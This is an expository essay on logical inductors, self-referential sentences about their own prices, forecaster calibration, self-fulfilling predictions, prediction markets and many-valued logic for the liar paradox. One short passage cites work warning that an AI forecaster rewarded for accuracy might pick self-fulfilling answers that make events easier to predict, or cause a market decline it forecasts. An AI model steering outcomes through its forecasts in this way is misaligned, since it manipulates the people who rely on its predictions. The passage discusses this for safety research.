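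The proof in the paper is shorter because it uses a general theorem about combinations of cash and shares. If a fast program can write down a combination of limited size for each day, and each combination is worth zero in every world consistent with the theory, then the market's price for the combination converges to zero. Let Rn be a ramp that is 0 if the price of χn is at least p, 1 if it is at most p − 1/n, and a straight line in between. The combination is Rn dollars minus Rn shares of χn. If the price is at least p, then Rn is 0 and the combination is empty. If the price is below p, then χn is true and each share cancels a dollar. The combination is worth zero either way, so

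Rn × (1 − price of χn) → 0.

If the price were below p − ε infinitely often, for some fixed ε > 0, then Rn would equal 1 on all sufficiently late such days, so the product would be more than 1 − p on those days and could not converge to zero. A ramp on the other side of p rules out high prices in the same way.

The same argument shows that the price eventually converges very fast. A program can write down 2^−n in about n binary digits, so the ramp can be 2^−n wide instead of 1/n. The factor 1 − price approaches 1 − p, which is not zero, so the ramp's value must approach zero. The price is therefore within 2^−n of the threshold from some day onwards. If that day comes before day 100, the price on day 100 differs from 0.8 by less than 10^−30.

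### Just below or just above

A market that posted 0.79 every day would be more accurate than a logical inductor. Every sentence would be true and every price would be wrong by 21 cents, while a logical inductor's prices are wrong by about 20 cents when the sentence is true and 80 cents when it is false. But a trader could gain 21 cents a day by buying from that market. If the market always posted exactly 0.8, every sentence would be false, and a trader could gain 80 cents a day by selling. To avoid exploitation, a market's prices have to fall on both sides of the threshold.

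The price also has to be below 0.8 on the right proportion of days. At prices very close to 0.8, a seller gains 80 cents on a false sentence and loses 20 cents on a true one. If eight sentences in ten are true, the seller gains $1.60 on the two false ones and loses $1.60 on the eight true ones. At any other steady proportion, either the seller or the buyer makes money. So the price should be just below 0.8 on about 80 percent of days.

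Garrabrant and colleagues prove a weaker version of this, which they call Recurring Unbiasedness. Take a sequence of sentences φ1, φ2, ... that a fast program can list and that the theory can decide, and give each day i a weight wi between 0 and 1. The weights must have an infinite sum, and fast programs must be able to specify them, possibly as continuous functions of the prices. The weighted average of

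(price of φi on day i) − (1 if φi is true, 0 if it is false)

over the first n days then has 0 as a limit point. This means that the average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, though it may move away in between. For the low-price sentences with equal weights, the average price converges to 0.8, so the fraction of true sentences has 0.8 as a limit point. If the fraction converges at all, it converges to 0.8.

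An example from the same paper shows why one can't expect more in general. Sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether an extremely distant digit of π chosen for that block is even. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should price every sentence at 0.5. If the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, then 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences are true, or 90 percent. If the fifth block is false, the fraction drops to 9 percent. A trader who buys every sentence at 0.5 is $444.50 ahead after the fourth block and $4,555.50 behind after the fifth, and so doesn't exploit the market. Recurring Unbiasedness allows similar swings in the low-price sentences.

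The swings disappear if we count only days that are far enough apart. A second theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, applies if a program has time to find out whether each selected sentence was true before the next one comes up. For example, if recomputing a price from day n takes 2^n steps, we can use days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. On these days, the fraction of true sentences converges to 0.8.

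The theorem about weighted averages also implies that no efficient trader can tell in advance which days' sentences will be true. A rule for picking days, such as "even-numbered days" or "days when some other sentence is expensive", is a choice of weights. If 90 percent of the sentences it picked were true in the long run, the average error would stay near −0.1, which would contradict the theorem. The obvious rule, "days when the price is below 0.8", has a jump at 0.8, so traders can't use it. They can use the ramp Rn, which gives weight only to true sentences. But if its weights had an infinite sum, the average error would converge to −0.2, so the sum must be finite.

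Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person finds the claim "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If the person becomes confident that the claim is true, their probability rises above 80 percent, which would make the claim false, so they have a reason to lower it. If they become confident that it is false, they have a reason to raise it. As 10am approaches, their probability moves back and forth until it is so close to 80 percent that they can't tell which side the scanner will report. The comparison gives the right final state, but the market maker reaches it by searching for an acceptable list of prices and posting only that list, not by moving back and forth over a day.

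### Prices of claims about prices

The person in the thought experiment knows their own probability very well, except for which side of 80 percent it is on. The Introspection theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues makes a similar exception for logical inductors. It concerns sentences φn, lower bounds an, upper bounds bn, and margins δn that shrink to zero. Fast programs must be able to produce all of these, though the bounds may also depend continuously on the prices. There are then errors εn, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

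- if the price of φn is between an + δn and bn − δn, the claim "the price of φn today is between an and bn" costs more than 1 − εn;
- if the price of φn is outside the range from an − δn to bn + δn, that claim costs less than εn.

Suppose the bounds are 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin on some late day is 0.01. If φn costs 0.65, the claim that its price is between 0.6 and 0.7 costs nearly a dollar, and if φn costs 0.75, the claim costs almost nothing. The theorem doesn't apply if φn costs 0.605, because that price is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

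In the proof, the margin gives traders room to change their orders. A trader who sees φn at 0.65 can buy the claim about its price without real risk, and one who sees φn at 0.75 can sell it. Since orders have to be continuous, the trader can't switch from no order to a full order exactly at 0.6 or 0.7 and needs a short interval to make the change.

The low-price sentences show that no proof can do without the margin. Without it, whenever χn cost less than 0.8, the claim "χn costs less than 0.8 today" would have to cost nearly a dollar. The theory proves that this claim is equivalent to χn, and a logical inductor learns to give such pairs nearly equal prices. So χn would have to cost both less than 0.8 and nearly a dollar. If χn cost 0.8 or more, the same reasoning would require χn to cost almost nothing. The margin prevents the contradiction because the price of χn eventually stays inside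 the excluded interval.

A logical inductor can still estimate the price of χn accurately, even though it gives only an 80 percent chance to the claim that the price is below 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of a quantity X between 0 and 1 as the average price of the k claims X > 0, X > 1/k, and so on up to X > (k − 1)/k. Let X be the price of χn on a late day n, and let k be 10. The eight claims from X > 0 to X > 0.7 each cost nearly a dollar. The claim X > 0.8 costs at most about 20 cents, because it implies that χn is false, and X > 0.9 costs almost nothing. The estimate is therefore between about 0.80 and 0.82, and larger values of k bring it closer to 0.8.

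Garrabrant and colleagues write in their shorter paper that their approach avoids the paradoxes of self-reference by allowing beliefs to be probabilistic. Avoiding the paradoxes also requires the continuity rule.

### Forecasters who face the same sequence

Statisticians discovered the low-price claim about thirty years before logical induction, as a problem for weather forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. In 1985, David Oakes and Philip Dawid each showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated for every possible sequence of weather.

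Vovk and colleagues describe a construction by Dawid in which it rains if the forecast probability of rain is below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. An opponent who knows a deterministic forecasting rule can arrange this, because they can work out its next forecast from the past weather. For example, it rains every time the forecast is 0.4, so that forecast is off by 0.6, and it stays dry every time the forecast is 0.5, so that forecast is off by 0.5. Every forecast the rule makes is off by at least 0.5.

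*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who can randomize escapes this result. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and the opponent must choose the weather without seeing the toss. If the opponent makes it rain on half the days, the coin divides the rainy days about equally between the two forecasts, so it rains on about half the days with each forecast and both are nearly right. If the opponent makes it rain more often, the forecaster can raise both numbers.

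A deterministic forecaster can also do better under a slightly different definition of calibration. The 2013 paper *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* gives the example of a forecaster who announces 1/2 on odd days and 1/2 − 1/n on even days. Under Dawid's rule, it rains on every even day and on no odd day. The forecasts converge to 1/2 and it rains half the time, so the forecaster looks calibrated to anyone who groups nearby forecasts together. The paper uses the example to show how much depends on the exact definition, and does not establish that a deterministic forecaster can do this for every sequence.

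This forecaster would not survive in a market, because a trader who noticed the alternation could gain about 50 cents a day.

Vovk and colleagues applied Dawid's sequence to their own deterministic forecaster in 2005. Their calibration tests assign each forecast to a group by degrees, so a small change in the forecast changes its weight in the group only slightly. If a forecaster passes all such tests, its forecasts on Dawid's sequence must converge to 0.5. They are still on the wrong side of 0.5 every time, but no one measuring them with finite precision can detect this. Paradox Resistance has the same form. In logical induction, the market also learns what the sentences mean from a list of theorems.

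*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) calls this weaker property continuous calibration and explains when it is good enough. A deterministic forecaster can achieve it even if everyone sees the forecast before acting, but can't guarantee classic calibration under the same conditions. Continuous calibration is enough for people whose responses vary continuously with the forecast. People need classic calibration if their responses jump at a threshold, such as someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 50 percent, or a referee who settles a bet by checking whether a price is below 0.8.

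### Whether the last digits act as a coin

A logical inductor is a deterministic program, but the last digits of its prices seem to determine whether the low-price sentences are true, much as a coin flip would. Garrabrant and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could give the market a random bit each day, but their theorem holds without one.

The comparison is partly right. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences converges to p under every choice of weights from a given set. On the widely spaced days, Unbiasedness From Feedback shows that the low-price sentences are pseudorandom with frequency 0.8, so to an efficient trader they behave like tosses of a coin that lands on "true" 80 percent of the time. On all days together, the theorems give only a limit point, not convergence, so the whole sequence has not been proved pseudorandom.

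A randomizing forecaster uses its coin for a different purpose, to keep the forecast hidden until the outcome is fixed. Vovk makes the order of events explicit by adding a random number generator to the game. Reality chooses the outcome first, and the generator then picks the forecast from the options that Forecaster has named. The options can be so close together that the coin affects only the last digits of the forecast. Forecaster may also bet against the generator, and can ensure that Skeptic's capital is never more than 1 + ε times Forecaster's capital from these bets. Skeptic can therefore get rich only if the generator's choices are not properly random.

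The market's last digits can't replace the coin toss in Foster and Vohra's result, because the truth of χn depends on them. Sorting the days into those with a price below 0.8 and those with a price of 0.8 or more shows the problem. The market fails this test completely, because every sentence in the first group is true and every sentence in the second is false. A randomizing forecaster passes the corresponding test, because the weather can't depend on the toss. The continuity rule protects the market by preventing traders from using the test. They can't see prices sharply enough to know the outcome, whereas in Foster and Vohra's result it is the forecast that whoever chooses the weather can't know.

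### Single questions and ruined days

Paradox Resistance describes long-run behavior, and Garrabrant and colleagues give no bound on how long convergence takes. It also doesn't constrain any single sentence. This is clearest from their theorem that if two computable markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. One can therefore take a logical inductor, "completely ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day" by setting every price to zero, and still have a logical inductor.

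To prove this, suppose some trader exploited the ruined market. A second trader could trade in the original market with the ruined prices of day 23 written into its program in place of the real ones, so that it placed the same orders as the first trader from day 24 on. Their net worths could then differ only by what they had gained or lost by day 23, which is a fixed amount. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

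The ruined market's low-price sentences refer to its own prices. On day 23 it gives that day's sentence a price of 0, which makes the sentence true and the price as wrong as it can be. Ruining the first million days in the same way would not stop the prices from converging to p.

The theorem therefore guarantees nothing to someone who asks a market just one question of this kind. The price depends on which traders are active that day and how large their orders are. Suppose the claim's threshold is 0.8 and one trader understands how the claim depends on its price. This trader buys one share at prices up to 0.79, sells one from 0.81 upwards, and shifts smoothly from buying to selling in between. The other traders overlook this dependence, think the claim is very likely true, and together order 5(0.95 − p) shares at a price of p. The orders balance at about 0.807, close to the threshold. If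 the others order four times as much, the orders balance at 0.90, where they buy the one share that the informed trader sells. The claim is false at that price, so the informed trader gains 90 cents, but the market price on that day is still far from 0.8.

If the same question comes up every day, the uninformed traders keep losing money. As their budgets run out, the informed trader's orders have more effect on the price, which moves towards the threshold. In the brain-scanner story, the theorem applies if the friend asks a new question every morning forever, but not if the friend asks only about tomorrow at 10am.

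## A claim that comes true if its price is high

Reversing the low-price claim gives a claim with two self-consistent prices, 0 and 1, instead of none. Let ψ1, ψ2, ψ3, ... be sentences for which the theory proves

ψn ↔ (the price of ψn on day n is above 1/2).

With the low-price claim, traders who pushed the price away from the threshold lost money. With this claim, such a push makes the traders right, so they don't take the losses that would correct the price.

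### The prices a logical inductor can post

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a theorem about these sentences, but one can derive the possible prices by adapting their proof for the low-price claim. *What would I do*, an online discussion of algorithms that predict their own actions, describes the general method, which is to assume that the price behaves differently from what you expect and ask how a trader could profit.

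If the price of ψn on day n were 0.7 on infinitely many days, ψn would be true for each of those days, and a buyer would gain 30 cents per share. If the price were 0.3 on infinitely many days, ψn would be false for each of those days, and a seller would gain 30 cents per share. In either case, a trader who holds only one unsettled share at a time could collect these gains forever at limited risk.

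For the general case, let Rn be a ramp that is 0 if the price is at most 1/2, 1 if it is at least 1/2 + 1/n, and a straight line in between. Rn dollars minus Rn shares of ψn are worth nothing in any world consistent with the theory, because ψn is true whenever Rn is above zero. The market's price for this combination must therefore converge to zero:

Rn × (1 − price of ψn) → 0.

Rn equals 1 on any day when its price is above 0.51, so the prices on those days must approach 1. A similar ramp below the threshold shows that prices under 0.49 must approach 0. The same argument works for any other distance from the threshold, so every late price is close to 0, 1/2 or 1. The derivation doesn't rule out a market that switches among the three.

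Prices near 1/2 must meet the same further conditions as the low-price claim's prices. If the price is near 1/2 on infinitely many days, the fraction of true sentences on those days must have 1/2 as a limit point, and the price on those days must eventually be within 2^−n of the threshold. The price can stay near 1/2 only if traders can't tell which side of 1/2 it is on.

A logical inductor can post 1 or 0 for ψn on every day n. Suppose the deductive process releases ψn on day n, and the market maker always posts 1 for ψn that day and searches for the other prices as usual. Posting 1 makes ψn true, and retracing the computation proves this in arithmetic, so the process releases only theorems. Traders can't gain by buying or selling a proved sentence at $1, and the other prices limit their gains as before, so no efficient trader exploits the market. If the process releases the negation of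 ψn instead, the market maker can post 0. Any computable pattern of zeros and ones works the same way.

A market maker could also try to keep the price near 0.5 by using what it knows about the traders' rules. If they would buy at 0.5, it posts exactly 0.5, which makes the sentence false. If they would sell at 0.5, it posts a price above 0.5 but close enough that they still sell, which makes the sentence true. The traders lose about 50 cents a share either way. This sketch ignores what they might gain in worlds that aren't ruled out until a proof arrives, so it doesn't prove that a logical inductor can keep the price near 0.5 forever.

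### How the market maker's choice comes about

Suppose the traders understand the claim and together order p − 0.5 shares, so they buy when the price p is above 0.5 and sell when it is below. The price-adjustment map then sends p to 2p − 0.5, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Its fixed points are 0, 0.5, and 1.

The market maker's search stops at the first price where the traders' possible gain is small enough. On day 5 the limit on that gain is about 3 cents, and the acceptable prices run from 0 to 0.073, from 0.427 to 0.573, and from 0.927 to 1. By day 10, only prices within about 0.002 of the three fixed points are acceptable. The search posts 0 if it tries 0 first and 1 if it tries 1 first, so the search order, which has nothing to do with the claim, can determine whether the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues don't specify the order, because their theorem holds for any order.

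The traders can decide it too. If some optimists also buy 0.6 shares whatever the price, the combined order is p + 0.1, which is positive everywhere, so the only no-profit price is 1. The optimists pay $1 for a share that is worth $1 once the proof arrives, so they lose nothing, although they never considered how the claim depends on its price. If they did the same with a claim that comes true if its price is low, they would pay $1 for a false sentence and eventually use up their budget. Pessimists who sell 0.6 shares whatever the price would hold the price at 0 and also be right.

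In *Logical inductors in multistable situations*, an online exchange about this kind of claim, one participant replies that the definition of a logical inductor doesn't require any particular answer. The algorithm's answer depends on how it weights the programs that act as traders. The participant adds that working out which weights lead to which answer "doesn't seem very interesting". That is reasonable for an arithmetic sentence nobody cares about, but less so for a claim that a bank will fail.

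Two logical inductors can also disagree forever about the same sequence of sentences. Scott Garrabrant gave an example when Sam Eisenstat asked whether a weighted average of two logical inductors is always a logical inductor. The example uses low-price sentences with a threshold of 1/2, all about the first market's prices. That market's prices for these sentences converge to 1/2. The second market has to withstand stronger traders, who have time to recompute the first market's price and check which side of 1/2 it is on. Its prices therefore approach 1 for the true sentences and 0 for the false ones. The second market is also a logical inductor, since the stronger traders include all the efficient ones.

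The average of the two prices is close to 0.75 for a true sentence and close to 0.25 for a false one. A trader who buys when the average is near 0.75 and sells when it is near 0.25 gains about 25 cents a share, so the average is not a logical inductor. The two markets stop disagreeing about any single sentence once both prices reflect the answer, but each day brings a new sentence on which they differ. Averaging wouldn't settle the high-price claim either. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is the threshold, and the claim is false at that price, so the price is off by 50 cents.

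### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Social scientists studied such claims long before anyone wrote them in arithmetic. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In one of his examples, a sound bank fails because depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. Merton required the belief to be false at first. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) drops that condition and counts any forecast that causes itself to be correct as self-fulfilling.

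Economists worried more about forecasts that defeat themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the activity it is about and so can't be accurate. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied by distinguishing private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, which may. They showed that a public prediction can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on it. In one dimension, their proof is the sign argument for f(p) − p. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts, also in 1954.

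Simon considered both a bandwagon effect, in which a forecast moves voters towards the candidate who is ahead, and an underdog effect, in which it moves them towards the one who is behind. Suppose a candidate would get 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and each point by which the forecast exceeds 50 adds 0.4 points to the result. A pollster who publishes 52 will see a result of 52.8. The accurate public forecast is 53.3, because 52 + 0.4 × 3.3 is also 53.3. With an underdog effect of the same size, the accurate forecast is 51.4.

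With a stronger bandwagon effect, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose 30 percent of voters always support Ann, 30 percent always support Ben, and the other 40 percent follow the forecast. None of these followers vote for Ann if the forecast gives her 40 percent or less, and all of them do if it gives her 60 percent or more. Between those two levels, the number who vote for her rises linearly with the forecast. Forecasts of 30, 50 and 70 percent for Ann are then all accurate, so the pollster can choose the winner without publishing a false forecast.

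According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some later critics thought that people's reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 results hardly ever apply. Vote totals, for instance, change by whole votes. This objection is weaker for bandwagons than for underdog effects. If a higher forecast never lowers the result, Tarski's theorem still guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, even when votes are counted in whole numbers. The objection still applies to downward jumps, as in Boeken and colleagues' example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and nothing else does, no forecast is correct.

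They propose forecasting the outcome separately for each policy. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the policy, and no hidden cause affects both the policy and the outcome, there is exactly one correct forecast for each policy. Forecasting this way also removes the multiple answers in Merton's example. "The bank fails if depositors run on it and survives if they don't" may be the only correct forecast of that form, but a depositor can't tell from it whether there will be a run.

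Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes the continuity condition by letting the forecaster randomize. In the Covid example, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and 0.501 is right on average, though wrong each time. Perdomo shows how to turn existing sequential forecasting methods into a random forecasting rule that passes a chosen set of such tests, even if the response jumps. With standard methods, the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observed cases.

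A forecast that passes these tests can still be a bad one to publish. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p gives an event the chance f(p) = 2p − 0.5, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, but its average squared error is 0.25 because the event is then a coin toss. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also exactly right, and they have no error. Perdomo proves that a forecasting rule can match the outcome's chances perfectly and still have the largest average squared error of any available rule. So accuracy in the 1954 sense doesn't determine which forecast to publish, even for someone who cares only about prediction.

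### Which prices are stable

Asking where repeated correction would end can narrow the choice. In the election with strong bandwagon effects, suppose the pollster first forecasts 52 percent for Ann, then always publishes the result that the last forecast would have caused. The forecasts rise to 54, 58, 66, and 70, then stay at 70. If the pollster starts at 48, they fall to 46, 42, 34, and 30, then stay at 30. A forecast of 50 is accurate, but a small error in either direction grows until the forecast reaches 30 or 70.

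Near a self-consistent price, moving the price from p all the way to f(p) multiplies the error by the slope of f, which is 2 at 50 percent in this example. Market prices may adjust more gradually. Moving only a fraction a of the way multiplies the error by 1 + a(slope − 1).

| Slope of f at the self-consistent price | Full corrections | Small enough steps |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Error grows | Error grows |
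| Between −1 and 1 | Error shrinks | Error shrinks |
| Below −1 | Error grows and changes sign each time | Error shrinks |

When prices adjust in small steps, a self-consistent price is therefore stable if the slope is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1. If f is continuous, there is always an unstable price between two stable ones, and it acts as a tipping point. For the high-price claim, the tipping point is the jump at 1/2. A trader with money at stake elsewhere may find it worth paying to push the price past a tipping point.

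Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a condition that rules out multiple answers. It comes from machine learning, where a company repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version has influenced. If the model's influence on the data is weak enough, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For one probability and squared error, the condition is that the absolute value of f's slope stays below some constant less than 1. So a continuous f can have two self-consistent prices only if, somewhere between them, the chance rises at least as fast as the price.

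When several prices are stable, the starting point determines which one the market reaches. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes this as a possible safety advantage for AI forecasters, since a system that only corrects its last forecast isn't selecting an answer to serve a goal. A system rewarded for accuracy might select the answer that makes events easiest to predict. The same paper shows that a market of many small traders has equilibrium prices close to self-consistent ones, but this result doesn't determine which equilibrium the market reaches.

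An arbitrary starting point can still lead to a bad result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of an AI model whose forecast of a market decline causes the decline by leading investors to sell. Economists study a related case called "sunspot" equilibria, where an irrelevant event determines the outcome because everyone expects it to. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* connects the 1980s work on sunspots to the 1954 results.

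### Prediction markets as coordination devices

Whether a real prediction market has several self-consistent prices depends on how strongly people react to the price. *Price as Focal Point* argues that a public price can coordinate people as private opinions can't, because it shows each person what others probably expect. The paper predicts that self-fulfilling effects are strongest when a price change lasts, the platform is prominent and credible, no other signal, such as a poll, contradicts the price, and the people reacting are mainly donors, officials and journalists. Complacent supporters or an alarmed opposition can still reverse the effect.

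The paper multiplies three features of a price change to form an index: how far the change persists, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely positions are spread among traders. It applies the index to the contract on a Trump victory in 2024 on Polymarket, a large online prediction market.

| Event in 2024 | Immediate price change | Change after four hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between Biden and Trump | +11.1 cents | +2.0 cents | about 0.15 |
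| Assassination attempt on Trump | +10.9 cents | +10.9 cents | about 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 cents | −2.0 cents | about 0.22 |

On this basis the paper predicts strong effects on behaviour only after the assassination attempt. It has no data on what donors, journalists or voters then did, so the prediction is untested. The index values are also rough, because they rely partly on verbal descriptions of trading in other studies. The paper has no figures for the concentration of positions, so it assumes the same level for all three events. One-sided trading raises the index, though the paper acknowledges that such trading can also be a sign of manipulation in a thin market.

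The index is also a poor guide to the paper's main example. Polymarket's price for Biden's withdrawal rose from about 19 cents before the debate to about 50 cents the next day. The paper calls this a weak signal because the debate's effect on prices soon faded. But the effect faded in the price for a Trump victory, which is little evidence of how the party reacted to the price for a withdrawal.

A price can influence an event without sustaining itself. The paper counts a price as socially consequential if the outcome's sensitivity to the price, multiplied by the price's volatility, exceeds some threshold. Suppose the self-consistent price is 0.50 and the slope of f is 0.2. Pushing the price up to 0.60 raises the chance only to 0.52, so a seller gains 8 cents a share on average and the price tends to fall back. For the higher price to sustain itself, the slope would have to reach 1 somewhere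 between 0.50 and 0.60. Nobody has shown that this happens in an election market. *Are polls probabilities self fulfilling prophecies* describes the evidence for bandwagon effects even from ordinary polls as "surprisingly limited".

*Price as Focal Point* draws its strongest evidence from finance. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied chance of a US interest rate cut that June fell from about 50 percent to 19.4 percent in a day, and traders used the new probability to reprice other assets. But the inflation figure alone gave them reason to reprice those assets.

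The paper also cites a comparison of platforms during the 2024 election, in which 93 percent of markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. It concludes that Polymarket, the most visible platform, was the least accurate. Strongly self-fulfilling prices should have made Polymarket look more accurate, so its last place is evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect. The evidence is weak because the platforms also differed in many other ways, including how much each trader could bet.

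## A market that trades in claims about truth

The low-price and high-price claims depend on prices, which a program can compute. A market could also offer shares in claims about truth, such as "sentence x is true". For most sentences this adds little, since a share in a sentence and a share in the claim that it is true should cost the same. But a share in a sentence that denies its own truth can't pay $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, because neither payment would be correct.

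### Tarski's theorem

In classical logic, where every sentence is either true or false, a theory can't state claims about the truth of all its own sentences. Tarski's argument for this has five steps.

1. Suppose a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a formula T(x), which is meant to express that the sentence with code x is true.
2. For T to express truth, the theory must prove T(code of s) ↔ s for every sentence s. Logicians call this requirement the T-schema.
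3. "Not T(x)" is also a formula, so the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ, the liar, for which the theory proves λ ↔ not T(code of λ).
4. The T-schema for λ gives T(code of λ) ↔ λ.
5. Together, these give T(code of λ) ↔ not T(code of λ), which is a contradiction.

Tarski concluded that only a richer language can define truth for a given language. Set theory, for example, can define truth for arithmetic but not for itself.

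Other logicians keep the T-schema and change the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) describes two main ways to do this. One gives up excluded middle, the principle that "A or not A" always holds. The other accepts the contradiction but denies that a contradiction implies every sentence. The market in this section uses Łukasiewicz logic, which gives up one form of excluded middle.

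### Degrees of truth

In Łukasiewicz logic, every sentence has a degree of truth between 0 (completely false) and 1 (completely true). If A has degree a and B has degree b, "not A" has degree 1 − a. There are two kinds of "or". The weak "or" takes the larger of a and b, and the strong "or" adds them, up to a maximum of 1:

min(1, a + b).

"A is true" has the same degree as A. The liar is the sentence "This sentence is not true", so if it has degree v, then v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

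A stronger liar negates the strong "or" of itself with itself. Its degree v must satisfy v = 1 − min(1, 2v). If v were 1/2 or more, the right-hand side would be 0, so v must be less than 1/2. Then v = 1 − 2v, which gives v = 1/3.

If the only degrees were 0, 1/2 and 1, the stronger liar would have no consistent degree. Assigning it 0 would make it completely true, and assigning it 1/2 or 1 would make it completely false, so it would amount to "this sentence is neither true nor half true". More generally, a liar that negates the strong "or" of n copies of itself needs the degree 1/(n + 1), so no finite list of degrees covers all these sentences. *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency* (Bacon, 2011) traces the general argument to a 1954 paper by Shaw-Kwei.

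A degree of truth is not a probability. If someone tosses two fair coins, the chance that the first lands heads or the second lands heads is 3/4, and the chance that the first lands heads or the first lands tails is 1. Each "or" joins two claims with probability 1/2, so no rule can calculate the probability of "A or B" from the probabilities of A and B alone. The Łukasiewicz rules do calculate the degree of "A or B" from the degrees of A and B alone. If both have degree 1/2, the weak "or" always has degree 1/2 and the strong "or" always has degree 1. The liar's degree of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that it has an even chance of being true.

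"A implies B" has degree 1 exactly when A's degree is no greater than B's. The sentence "λ is true" has the same degree as λ, so each implies the other to degree 1, and the T-schema holds even for the liar. *Infinitesimally False* (Demski and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) points out that the philosopher Hartry Field called this in some ways the most successful theory of truth he had considered, as long as it excluded words like "every" and "some".

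### Getting the rules from trades

Demski has also derived these rules from a market. Garrabrant and colleagues build classical logic into logical inductors through the truth assignments they use to value a trader's shares. Demski wanted to see which logic would result without this assumption.

In Demski's market, every share has a price between $0 and $1, but the share never has to settle at either value. Traders make money by predicting price changes. As in logical induction, the market maker sets prices at which it takes no risk. Such prices exist because the orders are either continuous or suitably set-valued.

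Short selling gives the rule for "not". A trader who sells a share in A without owning it owes that share and must set aside $1 to cover the debt. The dollar minus the debt is worth 1 − a, which is the value of "not A". Suppose Alice has 70 cents to spend on shares in A, and Bob has 30 cents to bet against A. At a price of 0.70, Alice can buy exactly one share. Bob can sell exactly one, because his 30 cents plus the 70 cents he receives make the dollar he must set aside. If the price later falls to 0.50, Bob has gained 20 cents and Alice has lost 20 cents, even though nobody has decided whether A is true.

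Simple contracts whose value depends on current prices give the other rules.

| Claim | Degree of truth | Contract with this value |
|---|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − a | $1 minus a share in A |
| A or B (weak) | max(a, b) | The more expensive of the two shares |
| A and B (weak) | min(a, b) | The cheaper of the two shares |
| A or B (strong) | min(1, a + b) | The value of both shares, up to $1 |
| A and B (strong) | max(0, a + b − 1) | Any amount by which both shares together exceed $1 |
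| A implies B | min(1, 1 − a + b) | $1 minus any amount by which A costs more than B |

One claim follows from another if a trader can exchange a share in the second for a share in the first without risking a loss. For example, anyone should be willing to trade a share in "the morning will be cloudy and it will rain" for a share in "it will rain". The strong form of "A or not A" is always worth $1, while the weak form is always worth at least 50 cents but reaches $1 only if A costs $0 or $1.

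This logic depends on assumptions built into the market. If prices must stay between $0 and $1, and $1 is set aside for each short sale, then "not A" is worth 1 − a. Demski acknowledges that the price range is an assumption. Sam Eisenstat has worked out a market based on intuitionistic logic, in which the prices of a sentence and its negation don't have to add up to $1. Treating beliefs as prices can therefore lead to different logics, depending on which contracts the market maker offers.

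### The price of the liar

Suppose the market maker lets traders exchange a share in any sentence for a share in the claim that the sentence is true. A trader can then exchange a share in λ for $1 minus a share in λ. If λ costs $0.40, the trader can buy two shares for $0.80 and exchange one for $1 and an obligation to deliver a share in λ. Delivering the other share settles the obligation, leaving a profit of $0.20. If λ costs $0.60, selling two shares gives the same profit. Only a price of $0.50 rules out a profit. Similarly, three shares in the stronger liar are worth $1, so each must cost a third of a dollar.

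Logical inductors also give prices near 0.50 to sentences that are true exactly when their own price is below 1/2. That 0.50 is a probability, because shares in those sentences eventually turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. A share in λ, however, is worth exactly 50 cents, so there is no uncertainty about its value.

On any given day, the market lists finitely many sentences, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a consistent set of degrees for them. Given any list of trial degrees, the rules can be used to recalculate the degree of each sentence. None of the rules has a jump, so this recalculation is a continuous map from a cube to itself and must leave some list of degrees unchanged. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max claims that what Agnes says is true, and Agnes claims that what Max says is not true. If Max's claim has degree m and Agnes's has degree g, then m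 = g and g = 1 − m, so both are 1/2.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that only one list is consistent. For the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", the condition is v = v, so every degree is consistent. Something other than the claim has to determine the price, as with a claim that comes true if its price is high.

### Evidence from a trader with unlimited wealth

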